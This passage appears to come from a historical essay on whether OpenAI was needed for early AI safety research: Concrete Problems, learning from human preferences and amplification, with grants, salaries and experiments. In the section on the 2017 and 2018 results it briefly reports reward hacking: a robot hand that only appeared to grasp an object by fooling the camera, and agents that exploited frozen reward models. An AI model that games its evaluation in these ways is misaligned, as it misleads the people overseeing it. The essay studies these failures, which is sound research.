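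MIRI published its own agenda for machine learning in 2016, and it shares at least two topics with *Concrete Problems*: limiting an agent's impact on its surroundings, and overseeing an agent whose work is hard to judge. The overlap looks like independent rediscovery, but the evidence for that is weaker because *Concrete Problems* also thanks Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's agenda.

These documents covered much of the content of *Concrete Problems* but were less likely to persuade people who trained neural networks for a living. Conn, who had watched the White House's symposia on AI that summer, noticed how often researchers insisted that nobody should discuss long-term concerns at all. Olah complained in his announcement that most earlier discussion of safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". According to OpenAI's post, many machine-learning researchers wondered how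 much safety research anyone could do yet. *Concrete Problems* listed small experiments, which addressed that doubt better than another argument about superintelligence would have.

MIRI was badly placed to write a similar survey. Even Open Philanthropy, which wanted more safety research, had strong reservations about MIRI's agenda in 2016. Steinhardt was a more plausible substitute, as a machine-learning researcher at Stanford who had already written on the subject. Stuart Russell was another. He was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and was about to open a research centre on safety. A similar survey would probably have come out within a year or two, likely with some of the same names on it.

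Written elsewhere, "Concrete Problems" might not have carried Google's name, which may have mattered more than any single idea in the paper. The acknowledgements end with thanks to the Google Brain team for providing a supportive environment and encouraging publication, and Google then advertised the paper on its research blog. Google, rather than OpenAI, was the institution that contributed something the six researchers could not easily have supplied themselves.

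### The alternatives in 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and three of the places where a safety researcher might have worked instead, so its grants allow a rough comparison between them. The sums below come from its 2016 page *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* and its 2017 pages *OpenAI General Support*, *Future of Humanity Institute*, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

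| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2016 | $500,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for its work with the Berkeley centre | July 2017 | $403,890 |
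| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year, nine times what it gave the Berkeley centre and eight times MIRI's later grant. It said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, under which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, rather than from the safety research. It also said OpenAI could become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years.

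Russell's Berkeley centre launched in August 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the same month that Conn interviewed Amodei at his new employer. The centre was barely operating by then. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute quoted at the launch, Russell was still hoping to find good doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, which would have paid for fewer than four people at the $175,000 salary and $125,000 annual bonus that OpenAI was offering new staff in early 2016. Students cost much less, so Russell could afford more people than that, but not a team of experienced engineers.

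The centre had an agenda and was free to publish. Russell and his colleagues had just released a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person achieve their goals while learning what those goals are. *Concrete Problems* cites the idea as one possible approach to side effects. The centre would have been a short walk away for Christiano, who was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley.

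MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute offered even more freedom, at least to people who wanted to do theory. Open Philanthropy had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small because it was unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research approach. The Future of Humanity Institute had a closer link to industry and had just written a paper with DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. Leike worked at the institute before he joined DeepMind, so a job there could also lead to one at a large laboratory.

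Working on a grant was also an option, since Christiano was already doing it. His Future of Life Institute grant and contract work had supported essays, a share of *Concrete Problems*, and some time at OpenAI. That kind of funding pays for one person to think and write, but not for engineers.

The two big laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had far more resources than their rival OpenAI, according to messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own replies. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 55 staff and 600 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks. That was about 11 GPUs per employee. He estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 and that Google Brain had around 100,000 in total. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left for Tesla,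 put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing.

Sutskever was asking for more hardware at the time, so he had a reason to make his competitors look well equipped. But even if he overstated Google Brain's supply tenfold, it still had more than sixteen times as many chips as OpenAI. People who moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016 or 2017 therefore cannot have done so because OpenAI already had more computers, though they might have expected that to change. OpenAI later said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, but that does not show it had the money.

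The emails also show that university posts were becoming less valuable. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters mattered less. By June 2017 his emphasis had changed. He explained that academic laboratories had been able to compete with Google when extra machines only let a laboratory run more experiments at once. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. Amodei made his choice before that shift was clear, while Christiano and Irving made theirs in the middle of it. Berkeley was a good place for them to write about safety, but it was getting harder to test safety ideas on the best models there.

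Freedom to publish distinguishes OpenAI from its rivals less clearly than its founding promises suggest. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI had said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, Sutskever wrote privately that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Two years later Brockman told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing." He was defending OpenAI after Karpathy had sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading conference, in which Google had 83 and the top universities 20 to 30 each, so he may have been exaggerating. Safety researchers at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind all published in those years, and it was Google Brain that had encouraged *Concrete Problems*.

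### Why they went to OpenAI

The emails are better evidence of how OpenAI recruited than of why any of these researchers accepted. Schulman was the only author on OpenAI's staff, so his outside offer is the most relevant to *Concrete Problems*. Assuming he is the "John" in Brockman's list of salaries, DeepMind had offered him $250,000 a year and he thought he could easily get $300,000. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other bids. Schulman could thus have worked at DeepMind for roughly the same money.

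Google could pay far more than OpenAI. Brockman reported that Ian Goodfellow, a leading Google Brain researcher he was trying to hire in early 2016, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year. If Google paid Amodei or Irving similarly, they took a large pay cut to join OpenAI. Musk had expected this from the start, and admitted in his draft of the founding announcement that the pay was low compared with what others would offer. Brockman later told him that OpenAI lost people almost only over pay.

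Something other than money and machines must have attracted those who came. OpenAI's leaders believed it was the mission. Musk told the founding team "We have right on our side", after conceding that their rivals had far more people and resources. Altman said much the same about DeepMind's offers. But founders would be expected to say this, and the mission explains the hiring of robotics engineers just as well as that of safety researchers.

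In the interview with Conn, Amodei said he worked on safety because of the failures he had seen at Baidu and Google, and because learning systems were beginning to control physical equipment, such as the power in Google's data centres. These were not reasons to prefer OpenAI. He could also have worked on safety at Google Brain, where he had just done so with the team's encouragement.

Open Philanthropy's account of its grant bears a little more directly on the choice of employer, though it records a funder's reasoning. Open Philanthropy wanted to work with an industry organisation that was advancing AI research and employed top talent, because it thought such organisations would be essential for technical safety research, especially if universities became less important. It judged OpenAI and DeepMind the two best fits, based largely on the views of its technical advisers. It disclosed that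 two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, already worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Because of those ties, the page is poor evidence that OpenAI was the best place for safety research, though somewhat better evidence of what Amodei and Christiano thought. If their advice shaped the judgment, they regarded DeepMind as the other serious place to do this work. Location may have helped decide between the two labs, since OpenAI and Open Philanthropy were both in San Francisco and DeepMind was in London. Friendship probably helped too. Karnofsky had described four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* as friends and advisers of Open Philanthropy in June 2016, before Amodei's move and well before the grant.

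The grant can't have attracted Amodei to OpenAI, because he arrived first. His presence may even have helped attract the grant. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research, and by then it employed two people whose judgment the funder already trusted. Christiano had done some work at OpenAI in 2016 while still at Berkeley, so he knew what it was like before he joined properly.

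Irving's early conviction about language models explains why he wanted to work on them, but it is a weaker explanation for why he left Google Brain, which by his own account was exploring them too. Olah's motive is the hardest to reconstruct. He stayed at Google Brain for about two years after *Concrete Problems* and worked on interpretability there, which suggests that he could do his research well enough at Google.

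OpenAI's small size is one plausible attraction that the salary figures and chip counts don't measure. In January 2018 Altman was considering raising money by selling digital tokens to the public. He consulted some of the safety team, found that they had "a lot of concerns", and told Musk that it was important to get the staff's agreement. OpenAI dropped the plan, though perhaps not only because of the safety team, since Musk also opposed it and Brockman said that the founders had been coming round to the same view. Google's executives would be very unlikely to ask a handful of safety researchers how to finance the company. Someone who expected the first builders of advanced AI to face dangerous choices might reasonably have accepted less pay and fewer machines for a say in those choices.

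For Amodei and Irving, the realistic alternative was to stay at Google Brain, which had more computing power, probably more money, and a record of publishing safety work. Both left anyway, and Olah followed. Three departures in about two years suggest that Google lacked something they wanted, though part of that may have been each other's company. Christiano had less to give up, since he had no post at a large laboratory and his grant would not have paid for a team of engineers. But DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 preference paper with him, so OpenAI was not his only way into a large laboratory.

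## Who made learning from human preferences work in 2017?

Christiano took up learning from human feedback when he started full time at OpenAI in 2017. He has since recalled that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to thought training AI on people's evaluations was impractical because the evaluations cost too much. They had some reason to think so, since a program learning a video game may need thousands of hours of play, too many to pay a person to score. But in June 2017, Christiano and five co-authors reported good results with no more than five hours of human time per task.

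### From clips to a reward

The work used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and learns to repeat whatever earns it reward. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model alongside the agent in a loop:

1. The agent acts in a game or a simulation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much of the predicted reward as it can. At the start it moves at random.
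2. The software takes pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two can't be compared.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices so far, and its new predictions become the agent's reward.

The steps run at the same time, so the person keeps judging the agent's latest behaviour as it improves.

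The person never gives a score, so the reward model has to get numbers out of choices. It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ be the total reward that the model predicts over the first clip and R₂ the total for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

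If the totals are 3 and 2, the chance that the person picks the first clip is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), which is 73 per cent. Only the gap between the totals matters, so 13 and 12 would also give 73 per cent. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win.

Training changes the network so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71 and caps the predicted probability of any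 choice at 95 per cent.

The person has to keep judging the agent's behavior throughout training. When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start for the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going forever. Leike explained why in a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. As the agent learns, it reaches situations that the reward model has never seen, and the model keeps making confident but wrong predictions.

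### What it achieved and what it cost

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most; better than the standard algorithm on Enduro, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
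| Moving forward on one leg by a two-legged robot | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, though changes of background confused it |

The robot tasks and the ordinary Atari games already had a true score. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it afterwards to grade the result. On Atari, they blacked out the part of the screen that displays the score. They also ran the same experiments with a simulated judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true score.

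Human judges were usually a little less useful than the simulated judge, but sometimes they were more useful. Contractors judging a four-legged robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the robot learned more from their choices than from the true score. In Enduro, a driving game, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for overtaking it.

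The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Each result with human judges on the robot tasks and Atari games comes from a single run. One of the authors judged two of the eight robot tasks, and the authors judged all the new behaviours, including the backflip. The claim that people with no expertise can teach an agent depends on the contractors' results. The contractors were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

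According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the paper, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The robot did flip, but far less elegantly than the one trained on people's choices. The post also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help the judges see depth.

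"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports in a footnote that one Atari run took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and a single graphics chip, and cost about $25. Five hours of human judging cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. Computing for 400 runs would have cost $10,000, which a university group could have afforded, so access to OpenAI's machines can't explain why this result came from OpenAI and DeepMind.

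### The academic forerunners

Academics had already done most of this on a small scale. In 2009 Brad Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and marks its actions as good or bad. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey from the University of Texas by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, explains that the agent learns to predict the person's marks and then takes the action it expects the person to mark highest. TAMER therefore used a reward model eight years before the preference paper, although it learned from marks instead of comparisons and Knox and Stone tested it on much simpler tasks.

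The idea of learning from comparisons came from other groups. Akrour and colleagues, whose basic approach the 2017 paper follows, asked people which of two complete runs was better. They worked with small problems and systems that could move in only four ways, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen by a programmer. Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short segments, as the 2017 paper does, but they simulated the answers with their own model instead of asking people.

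"Scale" was therefore a fair description of what Christiano and colleagues added, and achieving it took some work. A deep network can learn a reward from raw screen images with no hand-chosen features, but it needs many more examples. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took under a tenth as long. Short clips made that possible. People needed a moment to understand even the briefest clip, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which that moment no longer took up most of the comparison time. They also found that on the robot tasks, a model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained on exact scores.

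Each of these steps seems within reach of a good academic group. Nobody had taken them by 2016, probably because the tools the project needed were new. DeepMind first trained a deep network to play Atari games in 2013. The algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for the robots dates from 2015, and the one they used for Atari from 2016. With the same tools, the project could hardly have begun much before 2016. Other researchers had therefore had little time to try it, which makes it more likely that somebody else would have done so soon.

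### Who contributed what

Christiano has the best claim to have brought the idea to OpenAI. His undated essay *Efficient feedback*, on the explanatory-writing website Arbital, describes the experiment as still to be done, so he presumably wrote it before 2017. It may be the 2015 post in which he says he first discussed the subject. In the essay, he imagines a system that answers questions in ordinary language while a person rates its answers. To save the person's time, he suggests training an evaluator to predict the ratings and using it to train the system, with both learning in parallel. He also notes that comparisons have an advantage over scores, because scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved, while the question "which of these is better?" would still work. He called the approach straightforward in a sense but expected that making it work well would be hard.

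That is the 2017 algorithm in outline, applied to language instead of robots. Another of the essay's suggestions mattered less than he hoped. He wanted to ask people about the cases that would teach the system most. The 2017 team did this by training several reward models and sending people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

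Christiano had begun this line of thought, and had some funding for it, before OpenAI employed him. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) reports that he had a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". The essay identifies the cost of feedback as an especially important obstacle to that kind of oversight. The grant would have paid for 400 Atari runs and 400 five-hour judging sessions, with about $25,000 left over.

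Christiano had considered using only simulated feedback in the paper, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. By Christiano's account, Amodei, who was his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that going straight to real people would be more compelling. Amodei was probably right, because a simulated judge needs a formula to judge by, and the method is meant to work without one. A paper with no human judges would also have been closer to Wilson's, and would not have tested whether contractors given two sentences of instructions could teach an agent anything. Amodei's contribution depended more on his judgement than on OpenAI's resources, but he was in a position to make it because OpenAI had hired both men.

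Tom Brown's employer is harder to establish, because the preprint doesn't list one. The version that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings lists him at Google Brain, with a footnote mark beside the name. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), puts him at OpenAI. Most likely, he did the work at OpenAI and had moved by the time of publication. If so, OpenAI and DeepMind each supplied three of the six authors. Contractors were instructed to message "@tom" if they ran out of clips to judge, which suggests that Brown ran the human side of the experiments day to day. OpenAI's blog post also lists Alex Ray as an author, although he isn't an author of the paper.

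"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" doesn't list who did what, so outsiders can't measure DeepMind's share of the work. The acknowledgements thank both companies for encouraging the collaboration. Leike credited the group when he told Wiblin that "we train neural network to learn a reward function". In 2016 he had co-written a workshop paper on agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward, which is much the same problem as asking an expensive human judge. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so the project had support at the top of the company.

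Without Christiano, Leike could still have turned to colleagues at DeepMind who had worked on a closely related problem. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who both worked there and read drafts of the paper, had published a method a year earlier for learning a reward from scores that people give to an agent's behaviour.

The tools came from several places. DeepMind developed the learning algorithm for Atari, and Schulman and colleagues developed the one for the robots before OpenAI existed. The researchers wrote their code in TensorFlow, which Google had released to everyone. OpenAI supplied Gym, a free collection of tasks with a common interface, and all eight robot tasks came from it. Gym was a contribution by OpenAI as an institution, and no list of the five researchers' achievements includes it. But OpenAI gave it away, so a team at Berkeley or DeepMind could have used it too. If OpenAI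 had never existed, the physics simulator and the Atari emulator underneath Gym would still have been available, and working without Gym would probably have added weeks to a competent team's work, perhaps a little more.

### Why the two companies worked together

DeepMind announced the paper on 12 June 2017 as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. OpenAI announced it the next day, said that the two organisations planned to continue collaborating, and invited applications to its safety team. Leike said he hoped the two companies would do more joint projects and work more closely together.

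The available accounts don't explain how the collaboration began. The labs may have wanted to pool researchers, since few people anywhere worked on both deep learning and safety. The collaboration may also have replaced a race, in which case it produced one better result instead of duplicates. The split of authors between the labs fits this explanation, but it would fit just as well if Christiano had brought a finished plan to DeepMind and asked for help.

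Both sides described the result modestly. Amodei told The Register (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, 2017) that it was limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might one day give richer feedback in words, or by pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. Leike called the result a "small step" in a direction that few had explored.

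### Rival work in 2017

Two other methods from the same year show how close other groups were. In September 2017, three months after the preference paper, Garrett Warnell, Peter Stone and two colleagues released Deep TAMER, which added a deep network to the 2009 method. They had probably started before the preference paper came out, since three months is short for a whole project. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that the trained agent outperformed the people who had trained it, which shows that a person can teach a skill by judging it without being good at it. Stone co-wrote the survey, so it is not an independent assessment of his method.

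Deep TAMER is close to an independent rediscovery, but not quite one. It combines a deep network with feedback from real people, but the person rates individual actions as they happen instead of comparing clips. The agent also picks the action it expects the person to like most at that moment, with no separate stage of trial and error to learn how to earn the predicted reward over a long stretch of behaviour. This works when the person can see at once whether an action is good. It would be less useful for a backflip, where the crouch before the jump doesn't look especially good by itself.

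Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley came closer on the other half of the problem. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), they learned a reward from people's comparisons of two trajectories, mostly in simulated driving, and chose each comparison to be as informative as possible. But their reward, like Akrour's, was a weighted sum of hand-picked features, so the method couldn't have worked from the pixels of an Atari screen.

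In 2017, two university groups were using human feedback, one with deep networks and the other with comparisons, but neither had both. Somebody who read both papers could have seen how to combine the methods, though that is easier to say now that the combination exists.

Berkeley was the university most likely to make learning from human preferences work. Researchers there had already scaled up a related method, which infers a reward from demonstrations, to deep networks in 2016. Russell's group at Berkeley had also developed the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could count as a special case of it. Christiano himself was at Berkeley until 2017.

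### The DeepMind sequel

The follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), is the best evidence of what DeepMind could do. Four of its six authors were at DeepMind and two, Irving and Amodei, were at OpenAI; Christiano was not an author.

Ibarz and colleagues worked on a weakness of the 2017 method. An agent that starts at random may never give the person a useful choice between behaviors. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a long series of correct moves to score any points, preferences alone produced no progress. The researchers first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert player, then improved it with preferences. The combination beat pure imitation in most of the nine games tested, and adding recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

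They also tested the danger of a fixed reward model more carefully. They took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The researchers found no lasting failure of this kind when a judge kept giving feedback during training. But most of their experiments used a simulated judge, and real people often did worse. Some tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in a promising direction, and the agent got stuck repeating those movements.

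The sequel's choice of algorithm matters more for the question of credit than its scores do. It used a different family of reinforcement-learning algorithm from the 2017 paper, and Ibarz and colleagues concluded that learning a reward worked comparably well with either. They also stopped selecting pairs by disagreement, because it didn't help and slowed training. The method therefore didn't depend on a trick that only the OpenAI team knew. Any group with a working agent, a sensible way of collecting comparisons and the patience to keep a person involved would probably have got it to work.

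In the same month, DeepMind researchers released *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for getting agents to do what users intend, centred on a learned reward. It shows how seriously DeepMind took the idea, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind would have had the idea alone, because it builds on the joint paper from 17 months earlier.

### How long the wait would have been

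Christiano doesn't think the method needed him. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that he is "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". But he was answering critics who blame RLHF for speeding up dangerous AI, and it helps his defence if others would have developed it anyway, so the remark is weaker evidence than if he were only giving up credit. The substitute he names, Schulman's team, was also at OpenAI, so his remark is more about whether RLHF needed him than whether it needed OpenAI.

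If OpenAI had never existed and Christiano had gone somewhere else, the delay would probably have been short, perhaps six months and hardly more than a year. He had the idea and could afford the computing. He lacked a partner who was good at deep reinforcement learning, but both Berkeley and DeepMind had several people who were. The main risk is that he would have published the version with simulated judges, since Amodei would not have been his manager.

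If Christiano had not worked on the problem, the method would still most likely have appeared at DeepMind. Leike was interested, Legg would have supported him, and Pietquin and Piot had relevant experience. The sequel took up to 17 months, though the team did other things in that time, and it started from a working method and had help from OpenAI. Without Christiano, a first version would plausibly have come one to two years later. A university might have been as quick, but the work of 2017 suggests that it would first have produced a narrower method, which relied on ratings of single actions or on hand-chosen features, and would have needed another paper to reach the general one.

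These are guesses, and a sceptic could point out that most researchers considered the approach impractical until somebody showed otherwise. Such a belief can delay a field longer than a lack of tools. But the people at DeepMind, Texas and Berkeley evidently didn't share it, since they were already going to the trouble of collecting human feedback for their own experiments.

A delay of a year or two in the Atari and robot results would also have mattered less than it sounds, because the language models that later made the method famous weren't yet good enough for it.

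## Did amplification need OpenAI?

Preference learning stops working when a person can't tell which of two answers is better. Christiano described a way around this on 21 December 2014, almost a year before OpenAI existed. He imagined an AI system, Arthur, that takes whatever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. Hugh can ask Arthur for help before rating an action. Even a weak Arthur helps a little, so Hugh can supervise a slightly more capable version, which then helps him supervise the next. Christiano called this bootstrapping, and amplification is a later name for much the same idea.

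### Who paid for the idea and who criticised it

Christiano developed it in public over the next two years. In January 2016 he described its ideal form, a person who can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they could also consult the machine. Each simulated copy of the person can therefore consult further copies, without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym, and Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". That September he explained a more practical version to Kumar, in which people use one system to evaluate a smarter one, then use the smarter one to evaluate its successor. In *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016), posted on 2 October, he gave the central step its present name because "bootstrapping" had too many other meanings.

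The post credits his grant from the Future of Life Institute. The project summary in the institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) lists as one aim letting a human operator oversee work too complex to reason about unaided. But the grant can't have prompted the idea, since the institute didn't invite applications until the first half of 2015. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded both the grant programme and OpenAI. Without OpenAI, they would presumably still have had money for this kind of research.

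Christiano might not even have needed the grant. Open Philanthropy judged in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that eight of the programme's grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It didn't name them, but Christiano would fit, since he had published his idea before the competition opened. Amodei sat on the review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether he assessed Christiano's application, but he was helping to choose safety projects at least a year before he joined OpenAI.

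In January 2017 Christiano still gave his affiliation as Berkeley. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from that month, describes the standard he wanted a solution to meet. For any kind of AI that works, researchers should be able to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient, and this should stay true as the technology improves. Otherwise developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment. Amplification was a candidate for meeting that standard, and he had worked out its main parts before he joined OpenAI full-time.

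Most of the people who criticised and extended the idea worked outside OpenAI too. *Predicting HCH Using Expert Advice* proposes a version for AI systems that can't predict people perfectly, and *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda* reviews ALBA, an early form of the whole scheme. In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answer to each objection seemed to make another difficulty worse, and that no single version of the scheme looked workable to him. The idea drew this much outside attention as a series of blog posts, so it didn't need a company to sustain interest in it.

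### A question about salt and sugar

*Capability amplification* includes a small example, which shows how a full round of training would go:

1. A person receives a question that the model can't answer: which is more soluble in water, table salt or table sugar?
2. The person splits it into easier questions and gives each to a copy of the model. One copy explains that solubility means how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. Another gives 360 grams per litre for salt, and a third gives 2 kilograms for sugar.
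3. The person combines the replies and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.
4. The model trains on the original question and the combined answer, together with many other such pairs, until it can answer questions of that kind directly.
5. The person starts again with harder questions and the improved model.

The gains can compound quickly. Suppose every question needs three subquestions. In the first round the model can't help yet, so it learns to answer as one person would alone. In the second, it learns from a person helped by three copies of that model, which is like learning from four people. The third round is like learning from 13 people, and the tenth is like learning from 29,524. This is the best case, because it assumes that the model learns each round's answers perfectly and that the person always finds a useful way to split the question.

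The main dispute is over that second assumption. The people, or copies, don't have to work together efficiently, because the model can learn from a group that does even slightly better than one member. But some questions may be impossible to split. Christiano's own hard case, which he had no solution to, was writing a textbook on general relativity using people who have one day each and have never seen calculus. Nobody could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across a great many people who each grasp only a fragment and still have to write correct sentences about it.

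### The 2018 experiments

Christiano didn't originally think amplification was suited to a laboratory like OpenAI. In a 2016 post, he called it "unlikely to be a good research direction for machine learning researchers" interested in alignment, and recommended it to people with a philosophical bent. Two years later he was running machine-learning experiments on it. OpenAI may well have changed his mind by surrounding him with people who trained neural networks, though he could have changed it elsewhere.

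Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the results in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They trained a neural network on five kinds of puzzle, using a short hand-written program instead of a person to split questions. Shlegeris listed only a private email address, but according to a footnote he did the work while at OpenAI.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Times the researchers called the program |
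|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a trail lead after a given number of steps? | Follow half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by two others? | Find the values of the other two, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the entries that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
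| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Find the first point on the route, then ask how far is left | 24,000 |

The first task is the easiest to follow. Imagine 64 numbered boxes, each with a number inside that tells you which box to open next. Write σ(x) for the number in box x, and σᵏ(x) for the number you reach after k steps. To answer a question about an even number of steps, the program uses the rule

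$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

To find where 12 steps from box 5 lead, the program uses the network to find where six steps lead, then where six more lead from there. An odd number needs one extra step at the end. At the start of training the network's answers are random, but the program can work out two or three steps by looking in the boxes. Once the network has learned those, the program can use it for four to seven steps, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

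The network learned all five tasks nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but it used about twice as much computing per question because the system had to work out its own training answers. Amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues kept the number of calls low by training a second network to imitate the program and do most of the splitting. In real use a paid person would replace the program, so needing fewer calls could decide whether the method is affordable.

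The experiments were small. Christiano and colleagues didn't report what hardware they used or how much computing they did, but the layer sizes they list imply a main network of about 30 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They copied most of the design from the Transformer, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. The smaller of the two original Transformers had layers of the same width, and Google trained it in 12 hours on eight graphics chips. A university group could probably have afforded the amplification experiments, so OpenAI's computing doesn't explain why they happened there. Christiano's doctorate was in learning theory, according to Filan, so he probably needed colleagues who could build and debug neural networks more than he needed chips.

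The paper established less than its title suggests. The puzzles had known answers and contained no human language. A program split the questions, and it never chose a bad way to do so, whereas a tired contractor would. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results gave no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real tasks. Small errors add up in this method because each answer depends on several others. If a model gets 99 per cent of the simplest questions right and each harder level needs two correct answers from the level below, accuracy falls to about 85 per cent by the fifth level. The losses between levels were slight in the 2018 experiments, but a network could become almost perfect at those tasks.

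The results answered a smaller doubt about whether training would be stable when the model learns from answers its own copies helped produce. That was useful to know, and nobody could test much more without a good language model.

### Two groups that built the same loop for games

In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber at University College London published a method called expert iteration for the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves quickly. A search program uses the network to look many moves ahead and finds better moves than the network would alone. The network trains to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. DeepMind used much the same loop for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, and published it that October.

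The slow search corresponds to the person with several assistants, and the quick network to the model that trains on their answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "very similar". They saw both as related to dynamic programming, a much older technique in which a computer solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones.

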